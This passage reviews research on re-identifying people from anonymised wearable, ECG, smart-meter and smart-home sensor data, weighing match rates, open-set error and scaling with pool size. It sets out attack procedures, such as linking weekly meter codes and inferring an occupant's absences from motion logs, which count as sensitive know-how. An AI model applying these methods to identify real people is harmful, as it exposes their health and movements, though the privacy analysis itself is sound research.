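The demographic data matched more consistently in the test than it would in a real attack. Each participant answered the questions once, and Na and colleagues copied the answers into both the training set and the test set, so they always agreed. An employer and a health-care organisation would have asked at different times and in different words. The employer knows Maria's salary but probably not her household income. Because each combination of demographic answers has its own classifier, a single field that disagrees sends her record to a group that can't contain her. An attacker could use a method that tolerates mismatches, like the scoring in the Netflix attack, but would then have to search larger groups, where activity data identifies people less reliably.

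Both halves of the activity data also came from the same week and the same device, worn on the same hip. Na and colleagues tried other pairs of weekdays for the test set and got re-identification rates between 92.8% and 94.9%, so it hardly matters which days within a week the attacker has. The rate may change a great deal if one record comes from a device on a belt in March and the other from a wristband in October.

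A larger test on later rounds of the same survey suggests that such matches are fragile. In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) used three minutes of walking per person, recorded at the wrist 80 times per second, and no demographics. When they mixed the days before splitting the data into training and test sets, their best model's first guess was right for 41% of 13,367 people. When they trained on one day and tested on a later one, the best result was 5.2% of 10,770 people. They attributed the drop to people walking differently from day to day because of mood, tiredness or the position of the device. Na and colleagues got a similar result, 5.9%, from activity alone, but with a pool less than half the size.

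This still poses a privacy risk. In another version of the later-day test, the right person was among the top 1% of candidates, about 108 people, 32% of the time. Someone who also knew the target's age and sex could often narrow that list to a few people.

The employer would also have to deal with people who are missing from the shared file. Na and colleagues ran one open-set test, in which 60% of people appeared in both the training and test sets, 20% only in the training set and 20% only in the test set. The model could return "no match" when its confidence was low, and a correct "no match" counted as a success. For the 2003–2004 adults, the model was correct 90.5% of the time.

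This result came from an easy test. Only a quarter of the people in the test set were absent from the training set, and most of those probably had demographics that nobody in the training set shared, so the model could reject them without using their activity data. If only 50 of an employer's 1,000 staff were in the shared file, and its matcher wrongly accepted 5% of the others, the employer would get about 48 false matches and at most 50 true ones. Na and colleagues expect accuracy to fall substantially as the overlap between the two groups shrinks.

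### Unique in the survey, common in the country

In the terms used here, Na and colleagues achieved record matching, because the model predicted a survey record number and nobody learned a name. They argue that predicting a record number is mathematically the same task as predicting a name. This is true if the attacker already has a named file that includes the right person, but the survey can't show how often that happens.

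It also can't show that a matched profile is rare. NHANES included one adult for roughly every 45,000 in the country. Suppose a woman in the survey shares her six demographics with 4,999 other American adults, and that the survey picked people at random. The expected number of those others in the sample is 4,999/45,000, or about 0.11, so the chance that she is the only person in the survey with her profile is e^(−0.11), or about 90%.

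As with the walking-club list, this doesn't protect Maria from an attacker who knows she took part. When an attacker could know this, *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research* (2014) advises publishers to make sure nobody is unique even within the sample. Maria's employer may know which health-care organisation she uses but not whether she joined the weight-loss programme.

*Health Data in an Open World* (2017) points out that an attacker can identify someone correctly without being confident of the match. A wrong match can also do harm. An employer that mistakenly links a stranger's depression to Maria may treat her as badly as if the diagnosis were hers.

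Statisticians can estimate how rare a profile is beyond the sample. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* combines three estimators of population uniqueness in a rule for which the publisher needs to know only whether the sample exceeds 10% of the population. But such an average can hide people with unusual profiles. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* offers a model for judging whether a particular match is right. It found that an attacker could re-identify an individual with high likelihood even where few people are unique in the population. A 45-year-old Texan with a common income and a 91-year-old immigrant with a doctorate may both be unique in NHANES, but a match to the immigrant is much more likely to be right.

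### Steps and calories

In a small 2021 study, *User Identification from Time Series of Fitness Data*, Marchioro, Kazlouski and Markatos got high match rates without demographic columns. They used only daily steps and calories from two public collections of Fitbit data, which had usable data for 29 and 9 people. They assume the attacker has a nameless database with the first half of everyone's days, and has the second half of one target's days from elsewhere, such as social media posts. For each of the target's days, the method finds the most similar day in the database and gives a vote to the person it belongs to. It then picks the person with the most votes. The method can identify the target even if most single-day matches are wrong, as long as the right person gets more votes than anyone else.

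The best version was right more than 78% of the time in both collections, compared with 3.4% for guessing among 29 people. Daily totals in the national survey had matched 0.23% of adults. The results are compatible because Marchioro and colleagues had a pool less than a hundredth of the size and weeks of data per person instead of a few days. They also ran an open-set test, where the target was as likely to be absent as present. The method was then right between 50% and 70% of the time, while always answering "not there" would be right 50% of the time.

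Calorie data reintroduces some demographic information, because Fitbit estimates calories partly from what users enter about their own bodies. *What your Fitbit Says about You*, a 2022 follow-up by Kazlouski, Marchioro and Markatos, used steps, distance and calories to correctly infer the sex of all 16 people in a public dataset. It also correctly inferred whether people were overweight for all 15 whose weight was known, and whether they were tall for 15 of the 16. Three people had a unique combination of these traits, so a colleague who knew they had taken part could find their records from their appearance. Using hourly data with heart rate added, the study matched days to the correct one of the 16 people 93.5% of the time.

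Step counts reveal less without calorie data. *You Are How You Walk* (Surma, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used a week of step counts from 997 people in a German city. Given one person below the median age of 55 and one at or above it, the best model could tell them apart about 78% of the time, and it did equally well with a man and a woman. The figure for education was 65%, which the researchers think reflects the link between education and age. An attacker could use such guesses to narrow a search a little, but they cannot replace the exact age, income and birthplace that contributed most to the matching in NHANES.

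In all these tests, the attacker's data came from different days than the data in the nameless file. An attacker with data from the same days needs no machine learning. *When fitness data becomes research data, your privacy may be at risk*, a MobiHealthNews article by Luca Foschini of the health-data company Evidation and three co-authors, says that six days of step counts single out one person among 100 million. The calculation used above for Netflix ratings suggests that this claim is cautious. If two people have a one in 1,000 chance of recording the same step count on a given day, and days are independent, the expected number of accidental matches among 100 million people over six days is one ten-billionth.

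So daily totals gave the weakest matches in the national survey, but they are the easiest data to match when they are exact and cover the same days. Fitness apps also display these totals, and people post them. *Association of step counts over time with the risk of chronic disease* reports that the All of Us programme shifts dates. This makes an attacker's search longer but doesn't prevent it. If all of one person's dates move by the same number of days, the totals stay in order, and the attacker has at most 365 shifts to try. Rounding the totals would give more protection, because the attack depends on exact agreement.

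## Heart, brain and movement signals as identifiers

A watch calculates steps and calories from a much more detailed signal, with tens or hundreds of readings per second. Researchers training models to detect irregular heartbeats or falls need the signal itself. In small tests, it is enough to tell people apart almost perfectly. It is much less certain that the signal would be enough to pick one person out of thousands or to recognise someone months later.

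### What makes a signal personal

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage at the skin. Each beat appears as a small bump, a sharp spike and a broader bump. Their heights, widths and spacing depend on the heart's size and position and on the route the electrical impulse takes through it, all of which differ between people. A watch records the pulse by using light to measure how much blood is in the skin, and the shape of this signal depends partly on how stiff the arteries are. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, so the signal depends on the thickness of the skull as well as the frequency of the brain's resting rhythms.

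A person's gait, or way of walking, depends on the whole body. Koffman, Crainiceanu and Leroux (2023), in *Walking fingerprinting*, list stride length, pace, joint angles, foot shape and centre of mass. They identify people from a wrist sensor as follows:

1. Cut the walk into seconds, each with 100 readings, and reduce every reading to the overall strength of the acceleration, so that it matters less if the sensor slips round the wrist.
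2. Pair each reading with the one 0.15 seconds earlier, and count how many pairs fall into each cell of a 12-by-12 grid. Do the same for gaps of 0.30 and 0.45 seconds. This gives 432 counts for each second of walking.
3. For each person, train a model to tell that person's seconds from everyone else's.
4. Run all the models on a nameless walk, average each person's probability over the seconds, and choose the highest.

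The method made no errors on data from 32 people who had each walked about a kilometre outdoors. Neural networks replace the second step by learning which features of the signal to measure.

### Seventy-two studies with high scores

Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, reviewed 72 studies that identified people, or verified who they were, from wearable signals. The studies typically identified 86% to 100% of people correctly, and 1 to 300 seconds of signal could be enough. These are some of the results:

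| Signal | People | Amount of signal | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG at rest, one electrode | 46 | 2 seconds | 95.5% |
| ECG from sensor clothing | 33 | 10 heartbeats | 96.0% |
| Wrist motion while walking | 30 | 10 seconds | 100% |
| Wrist motion while brushing teeth | 51 | 50 seconds | 96% |

Chikwetu and colleagues conclude that the risk of re-identification is high, but the limits they list make this hard to accept for large datasets. All but four of the studies they reviewed had fewer than 100 people, and the largest had 421. Most teams recorded all their data in one session or in sessions close together. Every team also had a full list of the participants, so these were closed-set tests, in which no one had to identify a person from outside the list.

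The review included only studies that demonstrated identification, so it leaves out failed attempts. The range of 86% to 100% therefore describes how well identification worked in successful studies, under favourable conditions.

Only 25 studies reported on their participants' health, and they included just one person with an illness, a 60-year-old man with a heart condition who was the easiest in his group to identify. Illness can also make people harder to identify. Chikwetu and colleagues cite a study that used hospital ECGs and other records from 40,000 patients. It identified 94.6% of people overall but only 78.5% of those with premature ventricular contractions, which are extra beats that interrupt the normal rhythm. Results from healthy volunteers are therefore a poor guide to the risk of releasing hospital ECGs from heart patients.

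### The same person on another day

Koffman, Crainiceanu and Leroux also used a dataset of 153 volunteers who walked along a 20-metre path six times and repeated the walks between one week and six months later. The best method identified 98% of the volunteers when the training and test data both came from the first visit. With training data from the first visit and test data from the second, the best method identified 54%. The volunteers could wear different clothes and shoes on the second visit, and the sensor may have sat differently on the wrist.

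The method still identified 82 of the 153 people, whereas guessing would identify about one. Using more than about 50 seconds of the second walk did not improve the result. Koffman and colleagues think some people's walking had changed too much for a longer walk to make them recognisable.

More data did help in a later test on the national survey, where Koffman and colleagues used walking from daily life. With three minutes of walking per person and groups of 100, they identified 78% of people when they mixed the days and 28% when they tested on a later day. With thirty minutes per person, the figures rose to 97% and 59%.

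A person's heartbeat signal may change less over time than their gait. In one study that Chikwetu and colleagues reviewed, researchers recognised five firefighters almost perfectly from single heartbeats recorded up to six months after the training data, but five people are too few to settle whether heartbeats are more stable.

Chikwetu and colleagues suggest that this kind of change could be useful. If researchers knew how long a signal stays recognisable, publishers could withhold data until that time had passed. This would protect people from an attacker who has only new recordings, but not Maria Lind from a company that has kept her old ones, because her named recordings and the published nameless ones could come from the same night.

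### An ECG attack with strangers in the test

In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could link ECGs gathered from leaks, wearables or telehealth services to a public collection. The test was open-set, meaning the attacker did not know which people were in both datasets.

They combined five public databases, most of them recordings of people with heart disease. Their table lists 106 people, although the abstract says 109. They had no second collection of ECGs from the same people, so they simulated the overlap. For some people, the "known" ones, they put part of the data in the attacker's training set and kept another part for the test. They left the others out of the training set entirely. The attack has two stages:

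1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes eight seconds of ECG and gives a probability for each known person. The probabilities add up to one, so even a stranger's heartbeat has a best match.
2. If the highest probability is below a confidence threshold, the attacker rejects the match and records the person as unknown. Wang and colleagues set the threshold from the confidence scores that the network gives to the public data.

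According to the abstract, the attack reached 85% accuracy. At the best threshold, it wrongly matched 15.6% of unknown people to a known person and missed 12.8% of known people.

The paper's tables do not fully support these figures. Accuracy was 74% in the scenario that Wang and colleagues call realistic and 86% when every target was in the training data, so the 85% looks closer to the easy case. Another table gives error rates of 12% for unknown people and 18% for known people. Oddly, the share of known people missed also falls from 35.8% to 12.8% as the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.05. With the same network and test data, a higher threshold can only reject more known people, so something else must have changed.

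The test was also easier than a real attack. Both parts of a known person's data came from the same database, whereas a real attacker would usually have a recording from a different device and date. The five databases used different equipment, which took between 128 and 1,000 readings per second. Wang and colleagues converted all the recordings to 250 readings per second, but noise specific to each recorder may have remained, and the network could have used it to narrow down the candidates. The error rates are therefore a rough indication of what such an attack could do.

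### When few of the targets are in the file

The share of matches that are correct also depends on how many of the targets are in the file, as in any open-set attack. Suppose an insurer has ECGs labelled with the names of 1,000 customers, and 10 of those customers are in a research file with the names removed.

- The other 990 customers are not in the file. The attack wrongly matches 15.6% of them, which makes about 154 false matches.
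- Of the 10 who are in the file, the attack misses 12.8%. This leaves at most 9 true matches, and fewer if it links some of them to the wrong record.

The insurer ends up with about 163 matches, of which about 5% are right. In general,

share of matches that are right = *p·t* / [*p·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*],

where *p* is the share of targets who are in the file, *t* is the share of those whom the attack matches correctly, and *f* is the share of absent people whom it wrongly matches. Wang and colleagues report a total error of 14.2%, which is the plain average of their two error rates and suggests equal numbers of known and unknown people. With that mix, up to 85% of the matches would be right.

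The insurer could raise the share of correct matches well above 5% without a better neural network. If the file also gives sex and age group, the insurer can discard every match that disagrees with its own records. If one false match in 20 happens to agree, the 154 false matches shrink to about 8, and about half of the remaining matches are right. Or the insurer may know that the file came from one clinic and that only 50 of its customers, including all 10 participants, were patients there. Searching for only those 50 would give about 6 false matches and up to 9 true ones.

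A stricter threshold would also help, but *f* would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the matches to be right, and a threshold that strict would probably reject some of the 10. Longer recordings can reduce both kinds of error at once because the attacker can average over more of the signal.

### Ten weeks of wrist movement

The best evidence on long recordings comes from *WristPrint* (Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues, 2021), which used data from 353 employees in a wide range of jobs who wore a wrist sensor in daily life for ten weeks. The sensors took 25 readings per second and produced about 190,000 hours of usable data.

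Saleheen and colleagues trained a neural network on 20-second segments. Ordinary training teaches a network to separate the people it has seen, but one person's segments may still end up scattered across the embedding space, where a stranger's segments can easily land among them. To prevent this, they added a second quantity for training to make as small as possible:

*L* = *C* − *D* + *α·C*.

Here *C* measures how far apart one person's segments lie, *D* is the average distance from a segment to the nearest other person's segments, and *α* sets how wide the gaps between people must be relative to the spread within each person. Minimising *L* packs each person's segments closely together and moves different people apart, which leaves empty space for strangers' segments. To identify someone, the attack averages the network's probabilities over all the segments and returns "not present" if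 the highest average is below a threshold.

In the test, the anonymised file included 226 of the 353 people. With ten minutes of walking data, the attack correctly matched 90% of those in the file and wrongly matched 2.2% of the other 127. With an hour, it correctly matched 94% and wrongly matched 1.75%. The researchers also tried it on 25 people from a separate study, none of whom were in the file, and an hour of data gave false matches about 1% of the time.

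These error rates are far lower than those for the ECG attack, but the number of targets in the file still matters a great deal. The table uses the formula above and assumes constant error rates.

| Share of targets who are in the file | Matches that are right, ECG attack | Matches that are right, one hour of walking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 10% | 38% | 86% |
| 1% | 5% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

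This study also produced the 96% that Nebeker and colleagues quote for one day of wrist data. Saleheen and colleagues define risk as a weighted average of correct matches and correct "not present" results, so the figure is not the share of people the attack identified. If only 1% of the targets were in the file, a program that always returned "not present" would score 99%.

The 96% figure also depends on how the researchers converted other activities into minutes of walking. They estimated that six minutes of exercise carry the same risk as 40 minutes of walking, and eight hours of sitting or standing the same risk as 30 minutes of walking. On this basis they counted a typical ten-hour day as 150 minutes of walking. Someone releasing sensor data could use this ranking to decide what to remove first, such as workouts, although the data would then be useless to researchers studying exercise.

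Each participant's data came from a single device, so the network may have learned to recognise the sensor as well as the wearer. Accelerometers have small manufacturing errors, and Saleheen and colleagues mention an earlier team that recognised 53% of devices from those errors alone. Such errors could also help an attacker identify Maria, because her named account and nameless research record both come from the same watch.

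Nebeker and colleagues call identification from routine movement "a current reality". That seems right if the file covers a few hundred people and the attacker has hours of wrist data linked to their names. They also note that the data-sharing policy of the US National Institutes of Health lets researchers restrict access for privacy reasons but has no guidance on how to assess the risk from this kind of data.

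### How accuracy falls in a larger crowd

Saleheen and colleagues estimated that their network could represent about 2^56, or 7.2 × 10^16, different walkers, several million times the world's population. They calculated this from the entropy of the network's embeddings, a measure of how varied they are, which was 56 bits.

Such estimates are unreliable because they treat every kind of walk as equally common, when many people walk similarly. Rocher and colleagues tested a similar rule of thumb on other machine-learning methods, including face recognition. Its forecasts of accuracy in a pool ten times larger were off by about 38 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 for their own scaling law.

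The law is easiest to understand if a matcher is thought of as sorting people into groups of lookalikes. It can't tell the members of a group apart, so its accuracy, as with the demographic groups in the national survey, is the number of groups divided by the number of people. If there are *M* possible groups, all equally common, the expected accuracy among *n* people is

κ(*n*) = (*M*/*n*) × [1 − (1 − 1/*M*)^*n*].

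With *M* = 2,150, this gives 98% for 100 people, 80% for 1,000 and 21% for 10,000. These figures nearly match Rocher and colleagues' forecasting example.

In practice some groups are large and others contain only one unusual person. Rocher and colleagues therefore use a model called the Pitman–Yor process, in which people join the pool one at a time. When *n* people already form *K* groups, the next person starts a new group with probability (*α* + *dK*)/(*α* + *n*). Otherwise they join an existing group, most likely a large one. The number *α* (not the one in the WristPrint formula) mainly determines how varied people are in a small pool, and *d*, between 0 and 1, determines how often new types still appear in a large one. The expected accuracy is

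κ(*n*) = [1/(*n·d*)] × [Γ(1 + *α*)·Γ(*n* + *d* + *α*) / (Γ(*d* + *α*)·Γ(*n* + *α*)) − *α*],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Unless *α* is small, a simpler expression gives nearly the same result:

κ(*n*) ≈ [*α*/(*n·d*)] × [(1 + *n*/*α*)^*d* − 1].

The groups are a simplification for signals like gait, which vary from one recording to the next. Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for such cases and rely on how well the formula fits real results. The formula also covers only closed-set tests.

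The formula has two unknown numbers, so accuracy measured in one small group is not enough to predict accuracy in a large release. In the toothbrushing study, a watch identified 96% of 51 people. That result is consistent with 600 equally common ways of brushing, which would give 6% accuracy among 10,000 people. It is also consistent with *α* = 106 and *d* = 0.8, which would give 49%.

The walking data from the national survey allow a better test because Koffman and colleagues ran the same basic method on groups of different sizes. The parameters *α* = 97 and *d* = 0.35 fit the first three results, and the remaining values in the last column are forecasts.

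| People in the pool | Measured accuracy | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 78% |
| 500 | 50% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 2,500 | 20% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 11% |
| 13,367 | 9.7% | 9.6% |

The forecasts are accurate except the one for 10,000 people. The measurement for that pool size comes from a single run and is lower than the result for the larger pool, so the measurement may be inaccurate rather than the forecast.

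However, the forecast applies only to this version of the method. With 13,367 people, fewer than one in 10,000 of each model's training examples come from the person it should recognise, so it can do well in training by almost always predicting "someone else". When Koffman and colleagues repeated the person's own examples until they made up 10% of the training data, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 41%. Changing the method also raised accuracy in the later-day test. A fit to the three smallest groups predicts about 4% accuracy for 10,770 people. The basic method identified only three of them (0.03%), but a version that made a shortlist and then trained new models on it reached 5.2%. A publisher who uses the forecast to argue that a large file is safe is assuming that no attacker will improve the method.

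As the pool grows, accuracy falls much less for a shortlist of the top 1% of candidates than for a first guess. With the basic method, the shortlist included the right person 78% of the time in groups of 100 and 68% of the time among all 13,367 people. On a later day, the share was 28% in groups of 100 and 26% among 10,770 people. However, the shortlist grows from one person in a group of 100 to about 134 in the full pool.

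## Electricity meters and motion sensors in the home

A watch or an ECG patch records the person who wears it, whereas an electricity meter records a home, and everyone in the home adds to the total. Suppose Maria Lind lives alone and heats her water with electricity. These are invented readings from one of her weekdays:

| Time | Use per half hour | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:00 | 0.05 kWh | Asleep, with only the fridge and standby devices running |
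| 03:00–03:30 | 0.12 kWh | Up in the night |
| 06:30–07:30 | 0.90 kWh | Shower and breakfast |
| 08:30–17:30 | 0.05 kWh | Out |
| 18:00–19:00 | 1.10 kWh | Cooking |
| From 23:00 | 0.05 kWh | In bed |

One day of data like this proves little, because Maria could have spent the afternoon at home with a book, but a year of it shows her working hours, her holidays and how often she gets up at night. Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024), in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust*, list what earlier researchers inferred from meter readings, including when people wake and go to bed, how many live in the home, whether they are unemployed, which appliances they use and which television channel they watch. Many of these results needed readings more often than once an hour.

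### A new code every week

If a company replaces Maria's name in its meter data with one permanent code, her electricity bill can be enough to identify her record. The bill shows her total consumption for the month. If only one record in the data adds up to that total, anyone who has the data and has seen the bill can read her consumption for every half hour of that month. Cretu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which matching on monthly totals was almost 100% accurate.

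Re-pseudonymisation is meant to stop people from identifying a household by matching its records to a monthly bill. The company gives each household a new code, usually every week or two, so Maria might be 074375 in the first week of December and 076468 in the second. No record then covers a whole month, so none can be compared with her bill. Someone who knows how much electricity she used on a particular evening can still find that week's record, but has to learn something new about her for every other week. Many companies also publish hourly totals instead of half-hourly ones.

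This protection prevents researchers from following a home for long enough to see whether insulation or a new tariff reduced its consumption. Even the simplest before-and-after comparison needs two weeks of data under the same code.

### Piecing the weeks back together

Weekly codes work only if nobody can tell that 074375 and 076468 are the same household. Cretu and colleagues tested this on hourly records that the energy supplier EDF UK gave them under contract, covering 5,139 households for 49 weeks. Their attack has four steps:

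1. Write each household's week as a list of 168 hourly electricity readings, or 336 readings if gas is included.
2. Train a neural network on the first 40 weeks to turn each list into an embedding of 32 numbers.
3. Calculate the embeddings of all the households in week 41, and of one target household in week 42.
4. Find the week-41 embedding closest to the target's, and conclude that the two weeks belong to the same household.

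The training compares three weeks at a time. Weeks *a* and *b* come from one household and week *c* from another. The network adjusts its embeddings to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = max(0, *d*(*a*, *b*) − *d*(*a*, *c*) + 1),

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings. *L* reaches zero only when the other household's week is at least 1 further away than the household's own. For week *c*, Cretu and colleagues always took the most similar week from another household in the batch, because the network learns little from households that are easy to tell apart.

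| Method | Electricity | Electricity and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Comparing the readings directly | 5.2% | 12.0% |
| Best earlier attack | 14.7% | not tested |
| New attack | 54.5% | 73.4% |

With electricity alone, the right household was among the ten closest 81.9% of the time.

Earlier attacks needed weeks of history for each target household, which an attacker cannot get when codes change weekly. Cretu and colleagues tested their network on 5,139 other households that were not in its training data, and it still picked the right one 52.2% of the time. An attacker could therefore train a network on other meter data, including public data, and would need only a single week from each household in the target file.

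### Larger files, longer gaps and rounder numbers

In a file of 67,309 households, the attack on electricity data was right 29.2% of the time. Between 1,000 and 20,000 households, accuracy fell by about six points each time the number of households doubled. It fell by 20.3 points from 1,000 to 10,000, which is more than three doublings, and by 6.4 points from 10,000 to 20,000. Cretu and colleagues write that the decline slows significantly above 10,000 households, but this is mostly an effect of measuring it per household added rather than per doubling. The decline per doubling must eventually slow, because at six points accuracy would reach zero before two million households. These results are therefore of little use for predicting accuracy in a national file with tens of millions of meters.

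The attack also gets weaker as the two weeks get further apart. Cretu and colleagues compared week 41 with each of the eight weeks after it and found a general decline, with a steep drop once the gap exceeded four weeks. They suspect that some outside event changed people's consumption at that point, as weather and holidays can also do.

Keeping the codes for longer helps the attacker, who can average several weekly embeddings. These figures are averages over several pairs of periods, so the first row differs slightly from the results above:

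| Each code lasts | Electricity | Electricity and gas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| 2 weeks | 73.6% | 84.8% |
| 4 weeks | 84.2% | 90.2% |

Rounding the readings barely reduced the attacker's accuracy until the rounding was severe. Rounding to two decimal places, so that 0.2567 kWh became 0.26, lowered accuracy on electricity data by less than one percentage point. Rounding to one decimal place lowered it to 30.0%, or 66.9% with gas. At that level, 84% of the electricity readings became 0, 0.1 or 0.2, which would hide the savings of a few per cent that an energy-saving programme tries to measure. Milder rounding probably has little effect because the attacker still has 168 readings to compare.

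### From a match to an address

All these results are for record matching, in which the attack connects one code to another. To reach Maria's address through her monthly bill, an attacker has to link four weekly codes, which takes three correct matches in a row. At 54.5% for each match, Cretu and colleagues calculate a chance of about 16%, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier attack. They conclude that weekly codes fail because 16% exceeds the 5% risk limit of a data-sharing platform run by the United Nations' humanitarian office. With gas, the same calculation gives about 40%.

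In the file of 67,309 households, however, it gives 0.292³, or 2.5%, which is within the limit. A calendar month also usually includes parts of at least five weeks, so an attacker would need four links instead of three, which would reduce the 16% to 9%.

These calculations assume that each link succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. A household with fixed habits will probably match every week, while one with irregular shifts may never match. If the same 29.2% of households matched every time, the attacker could link the whole month of data for all of them. The risk in the larger file is therefore probably between 2.5% and 29%, and it falls mainly on people with regular routines.

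The attacker also has to know which links to trust. A useful sign is how much closer the best match is than the second best. With electricity and gas, a cutoff that lets through 5% of the wrong matches keeps 63.3% of the right ones. Cretu and colleagues report that this identifies 39.8% of households, but 63.3% of the 73.4% matched correctly is 46.5%. About 97% of the matches above the cutoff would be right.

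That figure comes from a closed-set test, which is close to reality here because a supplier's customers barely change from week to week. A company could make the attack harder by releasing a different random sample of homes each week.

Once the month is complete, the attacker compares its total with a bill that a landlord or former flatmate may have seen. Maria's supplier and anyone who gets into her online account need fewer steps, because they already see her readings under her name. They can search the file directly using one week of those readings, and they need only one link for each week they want to find.

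### What an unnamed log shows about someone who lives alone

An electricity meter can show that somebody was up at three in the morning, and a motion sensor can show which room they were in. The motion sensor's log has entries such as "M015 ON" with a date and time. Much of the research on such logs uses data from CASAS, a Washington State University project that has fitted homes with motion, door and temperature sensors and published the records.

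Lee, Lin and Owe (2019), in *PDS*, took six days from a CASAS home where an older woman lived with a dog. They pretended not to know the floor plan and worked it out with a few rules:

- Two sensors that often go off within ten seconds of each other are probably neighbours.
- Sensors that go off together between 2 and 6 a.m. are in a bedroom.
- Sensors that go off together between 6 and 7 p.m. are in the kitchen or dining room.
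- If a sensor goes off, the home is silent for over an hour and the same sensor goes off again, somebody has gone out and come back. If it is a bedroom sensor, somebody has been asleep.

The floor plan confirmed the rooms they had identified and one of the entrances. They then inferred the woman's routine from the timestamps. She seemed to go to bed after nine and get up after seven, and to have dinner between five and seven. In six days she left home for more than an hour only once, from 12:32 to 14:43 on 16 October 2009.

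Nobody checked this routine against what she did, and the dog may have set off some of the sensors. But the rules are simple, and the attack doesn't need a trained model. It doesn't need her name either, because a burglar would be interested in the outing whoever she was. Lee and colleagues describe an eavesdropper outside the house, but they replayed a published file, so anyone who downloads it can do the same.

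Other sensors add detail. A closed bathroom door followed by a rise in humidity suggests a bath or shower. Temperature and humidity can also reveal when someone comes home, because a person warms and moistens the air. *Bounding Privacy Leakage in Smart Buildings* (Alisic, Molinari and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this in a simulation of four flats in a Swedish test building. The simulated attacker had a mathematical model of how each flat responds to people, which was a strong advantage.

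They also tried hiding the arrival with random noise. With noise of about half a degree, the attacker's estimate of the arrival time was off by about six minutes, and with one and a half degrees it was off by about an hour. The arrival was harder to hide in the humidity readings, where noise of the same numerical size put the estimate off by only seven minutes. The building uses these readings to control its heating and ventilation, so more noise generally means higher energy costs.

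### Which resident set off the sensor?

When two people share a home, the sensor log mixes their movements. This is a problem for health research, because more trips to the bathroom at night may be a warning sign only if one person is making them. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of declining health in older adults whose researchers discarded all data from two-person homes because they couldn't separate the residents. Several teams have therefore trained models to assign each sensor event to a person.

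Song, Chaki and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Encoding-based Resident Identification in Multi-resident Smart Homes*, gave their model a map. If one sensor goes off in the bedroom and another goes off downstairs a second later, the same person can't have caused both. The method works as follows:

1. Join every pair of sensors with a line, and delete the lines that cross a wall or other obstacle.
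2. Give each remaining line a probability that someone at sensor *i* will go to sensor *j* next: *P*(*i* → *j*) = [1/(*d*ᵢⱼ + 1)] / Σₖ [1/(*d*ᵢₖ + 1)], where *d* is distance and the sum covers all the sensors joined to *i*. Nearby sensors get higher probabilities. A further adjustment allows for people staying where they are.
3. Simulate many random walks through the home, and use them to give each sensor an embedding that reflects its position.
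4. Train a neural network on the sequence of events, with the time, date and sensor embedding of each, to name the resident responsible.

The model assigned 94.5% of events to the right person in two months of data from a two-storey CASAS apartment with two residents. Without the map, its accuracy was 89.0%, while random guessing would get 50%. The order and timing of the events were therefore enough to separate these two people most of the time.

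The test was fairly easy, because Song and colleagues mixed data from the two months before splitting it into training and test sets. As with the walking data, accuracy could be much lower on a later day. The model also needed a log in which someone had already marked who did what.

Chen and colleagues set a harder task, using a different CASAS collection of 26 sessions in which pairs of people carried out 15 scripted activities in a home with 37 sensors. Each session had a new pair, so the model couldn't learn anyone's habits and had to follow people as they moved. For each event, the model uses the latest events assigned to each resident to estimate the probability that each resident caused the new one, then adds it to the chosen resident's history. Chen and colleagues trained the model to copy human annotators' choices.

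An early mistake can cause later ones. In one session the model gave resident A an 86.5% chance of having set off the first sensor and resident B a 50.7% chance. That makes "both" slightly more likely than "A alone", at 0.865 × 0.507 = 0.44 against 0.865 × 0.493 = 0.43. The model chose "both", which was wrong. When a distant sensor went off four events later, the model had placed both residents elsewhere and assigned the event to A, although B had caused it. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that keeps several possible histories and drops the unlikely ones later, and it assigned all five events correctly.

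They compared the basic method with assigning every event to one person, and added two other home-sensor datasets. For those two, they used a small language model and also gave it a written description of the home.

| Collection | People per session | All events to one person | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASAS | 2 | 58.0% | 75.7% |
| MARBLE | 1 to 4 | 72.9% | 82.4% |
| MuRAL | 2 to 4 | 55.1% | 77.3% |

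These scores are generous because they are calculated over 16 events at a time, with labels reset for each stretch. If the model swaps two people and keeps them swapped, the later stretches still count as correct. On MuRAL, the version without a language model was correct about 91% of the time over very short stretches but only 46% of the time over stretches of 128 events.

The model also makes errors when people are close together. In two of the eight CASAS test sessions, it assigned more than five minutes of one person's activity during dinner preparation entirely to the other. A health program using its output could record one resident's decline under the other's label.

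Both teams also used more sensors than most homes have. One of the collections in the table came from a home with nine pressure mats on its chairs and sofas. Chen and colleagues accept that the method may not work as well in an ordinary household, where nobody will label thousands of events by hand.

The researchers call these sensors privacy-preserving, partly because the sensors don't record who set them off. That is fair compared with a camera, but the method is meant to recover who did what. A company that uses it successfully can therefore no longer rely on the mixing of residents' data to protect their privacy.

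### A home has almost no crowd to hide in

An attacker looking for one person's meter record has to search thousands of homes, but one who already knows the address only has to choose among the people who live there. A random guess is right half the time if there are two residents, and always right if there is one. In k-anonymity terms, *k* can't be larger than the number of residents.

A single detail is usually enough to tell which resident is which, such as that one of them works nights, sleeps in the smaller bedroom, or is the only one who uses the stove. A relative or former partner already knows such details. The labels "resident A" and "resident B" therefore protect people from strangers but hardly at all from those who know them, who may also have the strongest reasons to identify them.

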